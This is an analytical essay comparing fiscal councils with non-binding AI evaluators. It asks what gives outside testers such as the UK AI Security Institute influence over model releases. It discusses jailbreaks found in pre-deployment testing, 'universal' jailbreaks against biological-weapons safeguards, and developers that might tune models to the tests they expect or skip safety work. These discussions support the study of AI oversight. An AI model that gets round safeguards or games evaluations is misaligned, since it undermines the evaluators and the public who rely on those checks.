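# What gives non-binding technical evaluators real influence over AI deployment decisions

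## What fiscal councils and AI evaluators do, and what counts as influence

A non-binding evaluator is a technical body that may assess and advise but cannot compel or forbid a decision. Fiscal councils, which assess government budgets, usually work this way, as do most bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A finance minister can present a budget unchanged after a council warns that its growth forecast is too high, and an AI company can release a model on the planned day after testers report that a determined user can get round its safety filter.

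Fiscal councils have a longer record than AI evaluators and exist in dozens of countries, whereas the UK set up its institute for testing AI models only in November 2023. Most of the evidence on what makes advice influential therefore comes from advice on budgets. The comparison is limited because governments publish a budget every year, while a company releases a model when it chooses and largely decides for itself what outsiders may see beforehand.

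### A fiscal council's year

*Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), the manual to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) database, defines a fiscal council as a permanent agency with an official mandate to assess fiscal policy in public and without partisan influence. The definition does not require power over the budget, and most councils play no direct part in setting policy. Some have a staff of three, others more than 200.

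A fiscal council's work follows the budget calendar. Before a budget, the finance ministry forecasts growth and tax revenue, and the council checks whether the forecasts are plausible. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81 per cent of councils have this task, while only 31 per cent prepare their own forecasts. When the government proposes a tax cut or a new programme, 39 per cent of councils estimate its cost (known as costing). After the year ends, the council can compare the result with the country's fiscal rules, which are numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending; 78 per cent of councils monitor such rules.

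Fiscal councils differ a good deal in what they may challenge. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council assesses the government's forecasts and its compliance with fiscal rules, and the finance minister has to present the council's reports to parliament. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office costs proposals for members of parliament, but it uses the government's economic assumptions for the first five years of a costing. If those assumptions are too optimistic, its medium-term costings will contain the same error.

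### Deficits and rosy forecasts

The case for fiscal councils starts from deficit bias, a tendency of governments to borrow more than a sensible long-run policy would justify. Gross government debt in the rich countries of the OECD rose from around 40 per cent of GDP in the mid-1970s to about 75 per cent in the mid-1990s. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis (2011), in *What should fiscal councils do?*, found no reason to think that a run of bad luck could account for a rise of that kind, and they reviewed six other explanations:

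- Voters or ministers lack information, or expect growth to pay for a tax cut.
- People are impatient. They intend to save, and then cannot resist the spending on offer today.
- The living leave the bill to children and the unborn, who have no vote.
- A party that may lose the next election borrows now, because its opponents will have to bear part of the cost.
- Each ministry or interest group presses for projects that everyone pays for, which economists call a common-pool problem.
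- A government that has promised restraint may later gain from breaking the promise, for instance by lifting output for a while.

The remedy depends on which of these applies. If voters do not know that a tax cut is unaffordable, a council that publishes the correct figure may be enough. If the present generation knowingly lives at the expense of the next, a better figure changes little, and Calmfors and Wren-Lewis saw a possible case for taking the decision away from politicians. When they wrote, no country had done so, and every existing independent fiscal institution was a watchdog.

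The bias is easiest to measure in forecasts, because the true figure arrives a year or two later. NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011) summarises a study by the economist Jeffrey Frankel of official forecasts in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. Their growth forecasts were also too optimistic. Frankel found a larger bias in countries with budget rules, especially in the euro area. Governments that were about to break a limit seem to have changed their forecasts rather than their policies. Frankel and Schreger (2016) found that between 1999 and 2007 euro-area governments avoided forecasting deficits above the permitted 3 per cent, while private forecasters did not. Countries with a numerical rule therefore have more use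 for an independent checker, because the government bound by the rule also writes the forecast.

A few councils are old, among them those of the Netherlands, Denmark and Belgium and the US Congressional Budget Office. Most were created after the financial crisis of 2008, when debt rose steeply and lenders and European institutions began to ask for them. Ireland, for example, promised to create one in its rescue agreement with the EU and the IMF in December 2010, and EU rules now call for independent fiscal oversight. The IMF counted 54 councils at the end of 2024. That is more than double the number in 2010, according to Alonso and colleagues, and more than triple the number since the financial crisis, according to the dataset manual. The two comparisons probably start from different years. The recent growth has come from emerging economies, which had 12 councils in 2014 and 21 in 2024. Even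 so, fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have a council.

### What an AI evaluator does before a release

Pre-deployment testing, the outside testing of an AI model before its public release, has four steps. First, the developer gives the evaluator access to the model. Second, the evaluator runs tests, broadly of two kinds. Some measure what the model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or copy itself to another computer. Others measure how well its safeguards hold when testers look for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing or structuring requests that gets the model to give help it should refuse. Third, the evaluator reports its findings to the developer, which may publish some of them in the system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and known risks. Fourth, the developer decides whether to release the model, when, and to whom.

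AI evaluators can be government bodies or private organizations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the British science and technology department, tests leading models with their developers' consent. CAISSI is its US counterpart, a centre in the Commerce Department. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, provides for voluntary agreements with developers and for tests of national-security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Private evaluators, such as the firm Apollo Research, test models when developers hire them or give them access.

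Developers' consent matters because an AI evaluator without access has to wait until the model is on sale, while a fiscal council can at least read the budget once the government has published it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. AISI has not asked for the power to set rules either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

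### Four design features

The IMF's *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils* (2013) concluded that well-designed councils can strengthen fiscal discipline. It listed strict independence from politics, work on forecasts, a strong presence in public debate and an explicit role in monitoring fiscal rules as features of a good design. Four similar features can apply to AI evaluators.

**Comply or explain** is a duty either to follow an assessment or to state publicly why not. For fiscal councils, this usually means that the government must use the council's forecasts or justify departing from them, but can ignore the council's views on everything else. Alonso and colleagues also count a political agreement that the government will generally use the council's forecasts, so a country can qualify without any legal duty. An AI version might require a developer to publish its reasons for releasing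 a model despite an evaluator's objection.

**Media salience** is how much press and public attention an evaluator's findings receive. It is hard to measure. The IMF database marks each council yes or no for "high media impact", based on IMF staff's judgement of how much the council publishes and how often the media refer to it. Findings must also be public to get attention, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

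**A legal mandate** sets the evaluator's tasks, powers and rights of access in law, rather than leaving them to agreement or goodwill. Austrian public institutions, for instance, must by law give the fiscal council the data it needs. The IMF database records what the law provides but not how far governments comply, so a council can score well and still wait months for data.

**Budget independence** is funding that those being assessed cannot easily cut. The IMF database records whether a budget is set by the central bank, sits within parliament's own budget, has a separate line in the state budget or has a comparable guarantee. It records separately whether funding is fixed for several years. UK AISI has £66 million a year and CAISI has $10 million, but the size of a budget does not indicate who could cut it.

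This last feature fits AI evaluators least well. The government that a fiscal council criticises often funds it. UK AISI examines companies, which cannot cut its budget but can withhold their next model. Secure access therefore gives a state AI evaluator much of the protection that secure funding gives a council. A private evaluator that depends on developers' fees may need both. When UK AISI's findings call for action by ministers, it is in the same position as a fiscal council, because it is part of a ministry.

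### Five levels of influence

Calling an evaluator "influential" means little without specifying what changed, since advice can lead to anything from a corrected footnote to an abandoned product. The scale below separates these effects. Its examples are illustrative, and each has a budget counterpart.

| Level of influence | AI example | Budget counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A changed document | The developer adds an evaluator's warning to the system card | The ministry adds a passage on risks to the budget report |
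| A repaired fault | The developer blocks a jailbreak that testers found | The ministry corrects a costing error |
| A changed date or scope of release | The developer waits a month, or sells only to vetted customers | The government postpones a tax cut or narrows it |
| A cancelled release | The developer never releases the model | The government drops the tax cut |
| A government measure | A government sets security requirements for developers | Parliament tightens a fiscal rule |

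The first four levels are ordered roughly by the burden on whoever has to act. The fifth differs in kind because a government acts, and its measure may bind companies that the evaluator never tested.

Real cases of influence are easiest to find where developers repaired faults that evaluators had reported. In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI director Beaumont (2025) reports that tests of biological-weapons safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal" jailbreaks (attacks that work across many kinds of forbidden request). Beaumont credits this sort of joint work with concrete mitigations. The institute is describing its own success, but the claim is credible because it is specific and because a developer can hardly block an attack it does not know about.

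Such repairs are not evidence that evaluations affected releases. UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If every model has them, their presence alone cannot distinguish models that are fit for release from those that are not. Official accounts of government measures have so far described intentions more than results. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings will inform policy decisions and help companies with deployment decisions, but it does not name a decision that they changed.

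### Would the decision have differed?

An evaluator's influence is the difference between the decision a government or developer made with the evaluator in place and the decision it would have made without one. Influence is hard to measure because nobody ever observes the second decision, which social scientists call the counterfactual.

Suppose fiscal councils in three countries each expect growth of 1.5 per cent next year. The first country's finance ministry had settled on 1.5 per cent before it heard from anyone. The second wanted to publish 2.5 per cent but put forward 1.6 because it knew the council would object in public. The third also wanted 2.5 per cent and published it, which led to a week of bad headlines. The first two councils approved the forecasts with little comment, so an outsider could not tell that the first had no influence while the second had lowered the forecast by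 0.9 percentage points. The third council appeared the most active but did not change the forecast.

The first ministry shows that agreement between advice and outcome proves little, because both can have the same cause. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis encountered this problem with fiscal rules. Debt in the OECD countries stopped its long rise around 1995, about when governments adopted deficit and debt limits. The limits may have caused the improvement, as some studies suggest, or a new political will to save may have led to both the limits and the improvement. The same doubt applies to fiscal councils, since a government that creates its own critic is probably more careful with money to begin with. It also applies to AI, since the developers that invite testers in may be the ones that would have fixed the faults anyway.

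A delay does not prove an evaluator's influence either. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security, which belongs at the third level of the scale. But CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as ready to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which makes the company's own satisfaction the standard. Crediting an outside evaluator would require evidence that its findings influenced the decision.

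The opposite mistake, as with the second ministry, is to miss influence that exists. When a government or developer expects an objection and acts before anyone raises it, the evaluator leaves almost no trace and may look idle. A company that knows testers will attack its biology safeguards has a reason to strengthen them before handing over the model. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI needed about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as it needed for the other. Anticipation of the tests may explain part of that gap, but so may ordinary engineering progress or fear of a scandal, and the figure alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

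An evaluator with no influence could also claim that developers act in anticipation of its assessments, so that claim needs its own evidence. Drafts from before and after an assessment would help, if anyone released them. So would a benchmark that the evaluator does not affect, just as private forecasts provide a benchmark for official ones. Occasionally, a release provides some evidence of what a developer does without a particular evaluator. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. This is a single case, however, and the company itself chose which model not to submit.

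## How advice without legal force can change a decision in theory

Advice can change a decision by informing the person who makes it. A finance ministry wants to know if it has miscounted next year's pension bill, and an AI developer wants to know if it has missed a jailbreak. But a minister who overstates growth to make room for a tax cut already knows the forecast is too optimistic, so private advice from the fiscal council achieves nothing. Economists who model fiscal councils have mostly studied this harder case, in which the advice has to reach people the minister depends on.

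*Fiscal Watchdogs and Sound Fiscal Policy* (Debrun, Gerard and Harris, 2016) uses a simple model to argue that a fiscal council cannot credibly constrain day-to-day policy directly. Elected politicians keep control of budgets because budgets determine who pays and who receives, as the economists Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun wrote on the policy site VoxEU. A council can still publish analysis, forecasts and perhaps recommendations, which help voters reward good policies and punish bad ones. Its influence then has to come through public debate, although Debrun and colleagues found only a weak correlation between councils' media impact and later policy changes.

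### Borrowing to look competent

*Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma and Debrun, 2016) models how a council with no power over policy could still reduce deficits. In the model, politicians differ in competence, and each knows their own competence better than voters do. Voters see how much the government borrows, along with some independent but unreliable evidence of its competence. A council makes that evidence more reliable. According to Beetsma and Debrun's summary for VoxEU, voters then elect competent governments more often, and governments of every kind run smaller deficits because they want to look competent.

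The model allows more than one outcome, however, and Beetsma and Debrun concentrated on one in which good and bad politicians borrow the same amount. Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof (2017), in *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils*, conceded that the earlier paper lacked a compelling reason for this choice. Their own model, which Beetsma and colleagues revised up to 2021, hides the borrowing from voters. It has two periods with an election between them:

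- services before the election = competence + luck + borrowing
- services after the election = competence − borrowing

Competence means the amount of public services a party can produce from given resources, and luck is the state of the economy. Voters see the services but not the government's true debt, because few governments publish a full account of what they own and owe. If the roads improve, the cause may be a competent government, a strong economy or borrowing.

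A government can therefore borrow to look able. Voters in the model are not fooled: they understand the government's incentives, work out how much it will borrow and discount the services accordingly. The government borrows anyway. If it borrowed less than voters expected, they would deduct a loan that it never took out and judge it less able than it is. Beetsma and colleagues compare the situation to a rat race. The country ends up with too much debt, and the government gains no votes from it. (The model also includes a motive unrelated to appearances, the temptation to leave the bill to a successor.)

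The temptation depends on how far an extra euro of hidden borrowing raises voters' estimate of the government's competence. Voters weight each piece of evidence by its precision, the inverse of its variance. With simplified symbols, the rise per euro is

(e + n) / (p + e + n + k)

where p is the precision of voters' prior belief about competence, e is the steadiness of the economy, n is the precision of news about the economy and k is the precision of direct evidence about competence. Suppose that all four equal 1. A hidden euro then raises the estimate by 50 cents. If a council's work increases k to 5, the same euro raises it by only 25 cents. If the work increases n to 5 instead, the euro raises it by 75 cents, and borrowing becomes more tempting than before.

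A council's effect on borrowing therefore depends on what it reveals. Direct evidence about competence reduces borrowing unless the government is very popular for other reasons. More accurate information about the economy increases the temptation to borrow, because voters who know that there was no boom give the government more of the credit for good services. This is awkward for fiscal councils, most of which check economic forecasts. But checking forecasts may also show voters how competent or honest a ministry is, so I would not read the result as a case against forecasting work.

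In the 2021 version, a better but still imprecise estimate of the debt has no effect. Voters already have a firm belief about how much the government has borrowed, and they can attribute any surprising figure to error. They would do better to commit beforehand to a voting rule that used the estimate, but nothing binds them to it on election day.

An exact figure does have an effect. In the 2017 version, Beetsma and colleagues found that a higher chance of voters learning the true debt always reduces borrowing and leaves both voters and the government better off. If voters have a 50 per cent chance of learning the true debt and a separate 20 per cent chance of learning the government's true competence, the incentive to borrow to look competent falls to 40 per cent of its full strength (0.5 × 0.8).

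### A worked example

The following illustration is much simpler than the published models. A government chooses an amount of hidden borrowing, b. It earns R·λ·(1−s)·b, where R is the reward its audience can give (re-election, say), λ is the weight the audience puts on results and s is the share of the borrowing that the council exposes. The borrowing costs the government c·b²/2, so each extra unit hurts more than the last. The government keeps borrowing until the gain from one more unit, Rλ(1−s), equals its cost, cb. It therefore chooses

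b* = Rλ(1−s)/c

Let R = 2, λ = 0.5 and c = 1. Without a council, s is 0 and hidden borrowing is 1. If a council exposes 60 per cent of it, hidden borrowing falls to 0.4, even though the council has not forbidden any borrowing.

If R = 0, exposure changes nothing. A government that expects no reward from its audience has no reason to borrow for show. It may still borrow for other reasons, such as leaving its opponents to repay the debt, but exposure would not affect those either.

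The example assumes that voters don't reward exposed borrowing but don't punish it either. *The Role of Independent Fiscal Policy Institutions (2011)* stresses that councils can also increase the damage to a government's reputation when it breaks its own fiscal rules. If voters punish each exposed unit as heavily as they reward each hidden one, the gain becomes Rλ(1−2s)b, and the incentive disappears once the council exposes half of the borrowing. The same paper argues that councils are likely to have more influence if they judge policy against the government's own stated objectives than if they only describe it. That seems plausible, since a minister can hardly dispute a standard that the government chose.

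### When the government is popular

Voters who choose mainly by ideology or party loyalty put little weight on results. If that weight, λ, is 0.1, hidden borrowing in the example starts at 0.2 and the same exposure cuts it to 0.08. The council achieves less because there is less hidden borrowing to correct.

In the full model, loyalty can reverse the council's effect. Clear evidence of competence is a risk to a government that would otherwise win on ideology, and a government less sure of staying in office cares less about repaying debt. If the government's lead is large enough, a council makes it borrow more. Beetsma and colleagues concluded in 2017 that countries should combine councils with formal fiscal rules, which limit this side effect.

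Popular governments also have the least reason to want a council. Beetsma and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations with random parameters to compare high and low transparency about competence for governments that start with an electoral advantage. In just under three quarters of the simulations, voters always preferred high transparency, but the government preferred it only if its advantage was not too large. In about 20 per cent, both always preferred high transparency. In about 6 per cent, both preferred low transparency when the government's advantage was large. These shares depend on the parameter ranges the economists chose, so they are not estimates for real countries.

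Some cross-country averages fit the prediction. In a sample of 58 countries, Beetsma and colleagues found that governments held an average of 54 per cent of parliamentary seats in countries with a fiscal council and 63 per cent in those without one. Countries with councils also scored higher on an index of checks and balances, at 4.57 against 3.49. But these comparisons don't control for wealth or the age of a democracy, either of which could explain both strong parliaments and fiscal councils.

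### Why a partisan council sends a weaker signal

An objection is informative only if the council would have stayed quiet about a better budget. Imagine that voters think a budget equally likely to be sound or unsound. An impartial council objects to 80 per cent of unsound budgets and 20 per cent of sound ones, so after an objection voters should put the chance that the budget is unsound at 80 per cent. A council that favours the opposition objects to every unsound budget and to 80 per cent of sound ones. Its objection raises the chance only to about 56 per cent, even though it never misses a bad budget. (Its approval would be very informative, but it rarely gives any.)

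A mere suspicion of bias has a similar effect. If half the audience in the worked example disregards the council, an exposure of 60 per cent works like one of 30 per cent, and hidden borrowing falls only to 0.7. Beetsma and Debrun wrote on VoxEU that a council's analysis can help enforce fiscal rules only if people consider it politically unbiased and technically sound.

They had earlier turned this idea into an index of "signal enhancement capacity", which they described on VoxEU. It scores the design of a fiscal council on four elements:

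- a mandate broad enough to cover the main things the government knows and the public does not, such as how accurate its forecasts are
- the ability to communicate with the public, for instance through free reports
- direct dealings with those who make the budget, for instance a duty on the government to explain why its forecasts differ from the council's
- independence from politics

One version of the index weights the elements equally. The other treats political independence as a necessary condition, on the view that a council controlled by a minister clarifies nothing, however well equipped it is. Scores varied widely in both versions. Councils with strong tools for informing the public also tended to have the independence to use them, and Beetsma and Debrun judged almost two thirds of councils relatively well designed.

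That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Beetsma and Debrun compared each council with the average and also passed those slightly below it, so a weak council could pass if the others were weak too. The index also covers only what a council can formally do, so a council earns credit for publishing a report even if nobody reads it.

The four elements apply fairly easily to AI evaluators. CAISI would fall short on communication if, as ABC News reported, it has stopped publishing its research. UK AISI publishes more but would fall short on independence because it is part of a ministry.

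### An AI developer in the government's place

The economists wrote about governments, so applying their models to AI companies is an argument by analogy. The terms correspond roughly as follows.

| In the model | Government | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Producing good services from given resources | Building capable and safe models from given resources |
| Luck | The state of the economy | A training run that goes unexpectedly well |
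| Hidden borrowing | Debt that voters cannot see | Safety work that the developer skips or postpones |
| Visible result | Better services before an election | A capable model, released early |
| Later cost | Repayment | Misuse, accidents and emergency repairs |
| Audience | Voters | Customers, investors, staff and regulators |

An outsider who sees an impressive model in March cannot easily tell whether the developer was quick because it was skilled or because it skipped a month of testing, so to that extent the incentive is the same. The developer probably knows its own competence better than outsiders do, which makes it closer to the politicians of the 2016 model than to those of the later one. The main difference is that a developer depends on several groups that want different things, whereas voters all have the same power over a government.

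Customers see what a model can do, what it costs and how often it refuses requests. They have reason to punish faults that hurt them, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes their files. But if a model helps a stranger plan an attack, its customers suffer no more than anyone else. Some would prefer weaker safeguards, because strict ones block legitimate work. For risks to third parties, then, customers may barely reward safety, or may even penalise it, and exposing a weak safeguard would do little to change the developer's behaviour.

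Investors see a company's accounts and whatever risks it discloses. They can reward safety generously when a failure would lead to lawsuits, lost contracts or a ban. If nobody else would impose such losses, a warning gives investors little financial reason to object to a release. Their pressure mostly reinforces pressure from customers, courts and governments.

Staff often know about a skipped test before any evaluator does. Those who joined partly because they care about safety can threaten to leave, and a developer that competes for a small number of specialists has to take that threat seriously. An outside report adds little to what the team involved already knows, but it may matter more to colleagues elsewhere in the company who have heard only management's account.

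Regulators and large public buyers see what the law or a contract entitles them to see. Unlike voters in the model, they can also commit themselves in advance. A government department could announce that it will not buy any AI model whose safeguards testers break within a certain number of hours. An imperfect finding would then affect the developer's decision because the consequence was already fixed. The evaluator would remain advisory, since the buyer would impose the consequence. Of the four audiences, this one seems to me the most promising for an evaluator concerned with risks to the public, provided that regulators or buyers are willing to make and keep such a commitment.

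### Where the comparison may fail

In the fiscal model, either voters or the government can decide at the outset how much information voters will get. When testing requires the developer's consent, the developer always makes that decision. By analogy with the popular government in the model, a developer whose customers already trust it has little to gain from an outside test and something to lose, while a distrusted newcomer may welcome one. Voluntary testing could therefore miss the companies with the largest market share.

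Fiscal councils' forecasts can also be checked against results. If a council expects growth of 1 per cent and the ministry expects 2, it will be clear within a year or two which was closer, and a few such comparisons can establish the council's reputation. Safety findings rarely get such a test. Suppose an evaluator warns that each release of a certain kind carries a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident. Even if the figure is right, there is a 67 per cent chance that 20 such releases will pass without one, and by then many people will have dismissed the evaluator as alarmist. A successful warning also removes the evidence that it was right, because the developer repairs the fault and no incident follows.

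Jailbreaks are an exception because the developer can quickly repeat the attack and see whether it works. An evaluator may therefore be able to earn trust with findings that others can check, and then be believed when it warns of rarer dangers. How far that trust carries over is uncertain, since an evaluator that is good at breaking safeguards may not be good at estimating the odds of a catastrophe.

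AI evaluators also cannot safely publish everything they find. A fiscal council can publish its whole calculation, but an AI evaluator that published a working jailbreak, or the steps by which a model helped to design a pathogen, would be helping attackers. It can instead tell the developer privately, wait until the developer has fixed the fault, or publish a verdict without the method. The public then learns less than voters learn from a council's report, or learns it later. Readers who see only a verdict must rely on the evaluator's reputation, so any suspicion of bias does more damage than it would to a council that shows its working.

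A vague finding, such as that an AI model has some vulnerabilities, may be nearly useless because it fits whatever people already believed, as the imprecise debt estimate does in the 2021 model. A figure that differs between AI models, such as the hours of expert work needed to break a safeguard, would let customers and regulators compare developers without revealing how to carry out the attack.

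The assumption that worries me most concerns rivals. An opposition party cannot pass a budget while the government pauses to correct its own, but a competing developer can release a model while another is still testing. Suppose that every unit of safety work a developer skips brings a gain of F from reaching the market sooner, whatever an evaluator later reveals. The formula becomes

b* = (Rλ(1−s) + F)/c

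With F = 1 and the other numbers as before, the developer skips 2 units of safety work if nobody exposes the shortfall and 1.4 units if an evaluator exposes 60 per cent of it. Even if the evaluator exposes all of it, the developer still skips 1 unit, because exposure removes only the developer's gain from looking better than it is.

Publishing test results may also affect companies unevenly. If an evaluator tests only one company and publishes what it finds, customers may move to a competitor whose faults nobody has looked for. Testing all the leading developers on the same terms would solve that problem, but it would not reduce F. Reducing F would require a penalty for releasing too early or an agreement among the rivals to wait.

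## Cross-country statistics on forecasts and fiscal rules

Countries with a fiscal council tend to forecast their budgets more accurately than countries without one, and they also seem to comply better with fiscal rules. The evidence that councils reduce deficits or debt is mixed. The statistics don't reliably show which design features make a council effective.

Better forecasts and smaller deficits indicate different levels of influence. A finance ministry can correct a forecast by changing a document, but it may have to raise a tax or drop a programme to keep to a deficit limit. Advice is therefore likely to improve forecasts more easily than it reduces deficits, and the results broadly fit this pattern.

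### Comparing each country with itself

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, used the budget plans that 27 EU countries have submitted under EU rules since 1999. They first compared averages and found that where a fiscal council existed, forecasts of the primary balance (revenue minus spending, excluding interest on debt) were less optimistic by about 0.7 per cent of GDP, and growth forecasts by a little over 0.1 percentage points.

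Averages like these can mislead, because careful governments may be more likely to create councils (self-selection). A government that has just become more disciplined may also create one to advertise its discipline (reverse causality). Or a debt crisis may lead to both a new council and a new team at the finance ministry, and the better results may be due to the team.

Beetsma and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing each country with its own past. Suppose a country's typical forecast error falls from 2.5 to 1.2 per cent of GDP after it creates a council, while errors elsewhere fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent over the same years. The country improved by 1.3 points and the others by 0.5, so the comparison credits the council with 0.8. In symbols, for country i in year t:

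error(i,t) = μ(i) + δ(t) + α·rules(i,t−1) + β·council(i,t−1) + γ·controls(i,t−1) + ε(i,t)

- The error is the forecast made in the previous year minus the estimate made in the following year. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
- μ is a country fixed effect, which absorbs everything permanent about a country, such as a cautious political culture.
- δ is a year fixed effect, which absorbs whatever hit all the countries at once, such as a worldwide recession.
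- "Rules" is an index of how tightly fiscal rules bind the government.
- "Council" is 1 if a council was active in the previous year and 0 if not.
- The controls are public debt and the output gap, which is the distance between actual output and its normal level.
- ε is everything else.

β is the change in the error that goes with having a council. Beetsma and colleagues estimated it twice for each kind of forecast, once for bias (the average error) and once for accuracy (the average size of the error, regardless of direction). A ministry that is 2 points too optimistic one year and 2 points too pessimistic the next has no bias, but its forecasts are still inaccurate.

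| Outcome | Estimated effect of a council | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts | −0.34 | 0.29 |
| Size of errors in growth forecasts | +0.25 | 0.43 |
| Optimism of primary-balance forecasts | −0.74 | 0.53 |
| Size of errors in primary-balance forecasts | −1.13 | 0.60 |
| Margin by which a country meets its fiscal rules | +1.06 | 0.55 |

Growth figures are in percentage points and the rest in per cent of GDP.

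### More accurate budgets, but not clearly more accurate growth forecasts

The clearest result on forecasts is that having a council is associated with forecast errors for the primary balance that are smaller by about 1.1 per cent of GDP. This difference is large, at about two thirds of the average error in the sample, but the estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.6, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 2.3 points to no change. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. If there were no real association, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero in somewhat under a tenth of such studies.

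It is also the only one of the four main forecast results to pass even that test. If councils had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about one in three. In the result's favour, it changed little when Beetsma and colleagues altered the equation. The estimated reduction ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 points across their versions, although the largest figure was not statistically significant.

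The evidence on optimistic bias is weaker. Beetsma and colleagues concluded that councils seem to eliminate this bias in budget forecasts, but their main estimate of −0.74 is not significant. An estimate that allows two years for a council to have an effect is −0.64, and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. It would be fairer to say that councils may reduce the bias.

Councils had no clear effect on growth forecasts on either measure. In the simple averages, countries with councils had growth errors about half a point smaller, but the estimate changed sign once Beetsma and colleagues compared each country with itself. The original gap may therefore have reflected which countries had councils, and when, more than what the councils did.

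Beetsma and colleagues suggest that the difference between growth and budget forecasts comes from competition. Many organisations publish growth forecasts, so a ministry that strays far from the consensus is easy to spot. Few outsiders can work out how much revenue a tax change will bring, so a council that challenges the ministry's figure has little competition. If this explanation is right, an AI evaluator may be most useful where a developer has a near-monopoly on information, such as the behaviour of an unreleased model, and least useful where customers can run the same tests.

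Tighter fiscal rules went with more optimistic budget forecasts, as Frankel and Schreger also found. Tighter rules also seemed to weaken the effect of fiscal councils. Beetsma and colleagues estimated a council's effect on growth optimism as −0.84 + 0.26 × the index of rule strength, so the reduction in optimism disappears at an index value of about 3.3. Governments under strict limits may resist their councils harder.

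### Keeping to the rules

Compliance with fiscal rules is a harder test, because councils do not set taxes or spending. Beetsma and colleagues measured how far governments' fiscal outcomes were from the limits set by their rules. On average, governments missed their budget-balance rules by 0.94 per cent of GDP and met their expenditure rules with 0.31 per cent to spare.

Having a fiscal council was associated with an improvement of 1.06 per cent of GDP across the two kinds of rule, again significant at the 10 per cent level. That would be enough to close the average gap for budget-balance rules. The estimate stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2 when Beetsma and colleagues controlled for political conditions, such as the government's ideology or frequent changes of cabinet, though it was no longer significant in two of five versions. They found no improvement for debt rules. Debt is the sum of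 many past decisions and reacts to shocks that no government controls, so a council could hardly change it quickly.

To examine how a council might improve compliance, Beetsma and colleagues added the error in the budget forecast to the equation. More optimistic plans went with worse compliance, and the council's effect was no longer statistically significant. They inferred that councils work largely through better forecasts, because a government that plans with realistic revenue is less likely to overshoot its limit. The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. An effect can lose significance because it has become smaller or merely because the estimate has become less precise.

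The measure of compliance is also crude. It does not account for escape clauses, which legally suspend a rule in a recession or other emergency, and it cannot detect creative accounting, such as moving spending to a body outside the official budget. Beetsma and colleagues warn that councils might even encourage creative accounting by making open breaches more embarrassing. AI evaluators face a similar risk, since a developer could improve its results on the tests it expects without making the model safer in other respects.

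Countries still often breach their fiscal rules. According to the IMF, about 60 per cent of advanced economies failed to comply with their debt rules between 2014 and 2019, and 20 per cent breached their deficit limits. In emerging and developing economies, about 40 per cent breached each kind of rule. Many countries already had fiscal councils in those years, and the pandemic had not yet given governments a good reason to suspend their rules.

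### When the EU requires a council

Fixed effects remove permanent differences between countries, but not changes that coincide with the council's creation. This matters especially in Europe, where a 2011 EU directive required member states to have independent bodies monitor their national fiscal rules. Measures in 2013 repeated the obligation for euro-area countries. Of the 27 councils that countries had created since 2007, 20 were European.

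When a country creates a fiscal council because the EU requires it, the decision reveals little about the country's own attitude to debt, so self-selection is less of a concern. But the requirement came with closer EU surveillance of budgets, and in many countries it coincided with recovery from a debt crisis. Year effects control for these influences only if they affected every country equally.

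Greece shows why it is difficult to attribute better forecasts to a budget office. In *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022) recall that Greece at first grossly underestimated its 2009 deficit, which set off the unrest in euro-area debt markets. Its parliamentary budget office opened in 2010. Few governments make an error that large twice, so Greek forecasts would probably have improved with or without the office.

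One remedy is to use an instrument, a variable that makes a country more likely to create a council but has no other connection with its forecasts. The 2018 study tried several candidates, including euro membership and the share of old people in the population, and found none suitable. It suggests that whatever drives both institutions and forecasts probably changes slowly, in which case the country effects would capture it. A debt crisis is an exception, because it can affect both and develops quickly.

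### Following countries as they adopt

Later researchers have used methods designed for causal questions. In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) used a staggered difference-in-differences design to study 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Because these countries introduced councils in different years, they could compare countries that had a council with countries that had not yet adopted one, whose forecasts can show what might have happened without it.

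The older method, a regression with country and year effects, can give wrong estimates when countries create councils at different times. Suppose that country A creates a council in 2005 and its forecast errors then shrink by 0.1 points a year for a decade. Country B creates one in 2010 and improves at the same pace. If the regression uses A as part of the comparison for B, B's council may appear to have had no effect, because both countries improved equally after 2010. Newer methods avoid using countries that already have a council, such as A, as comparisons.

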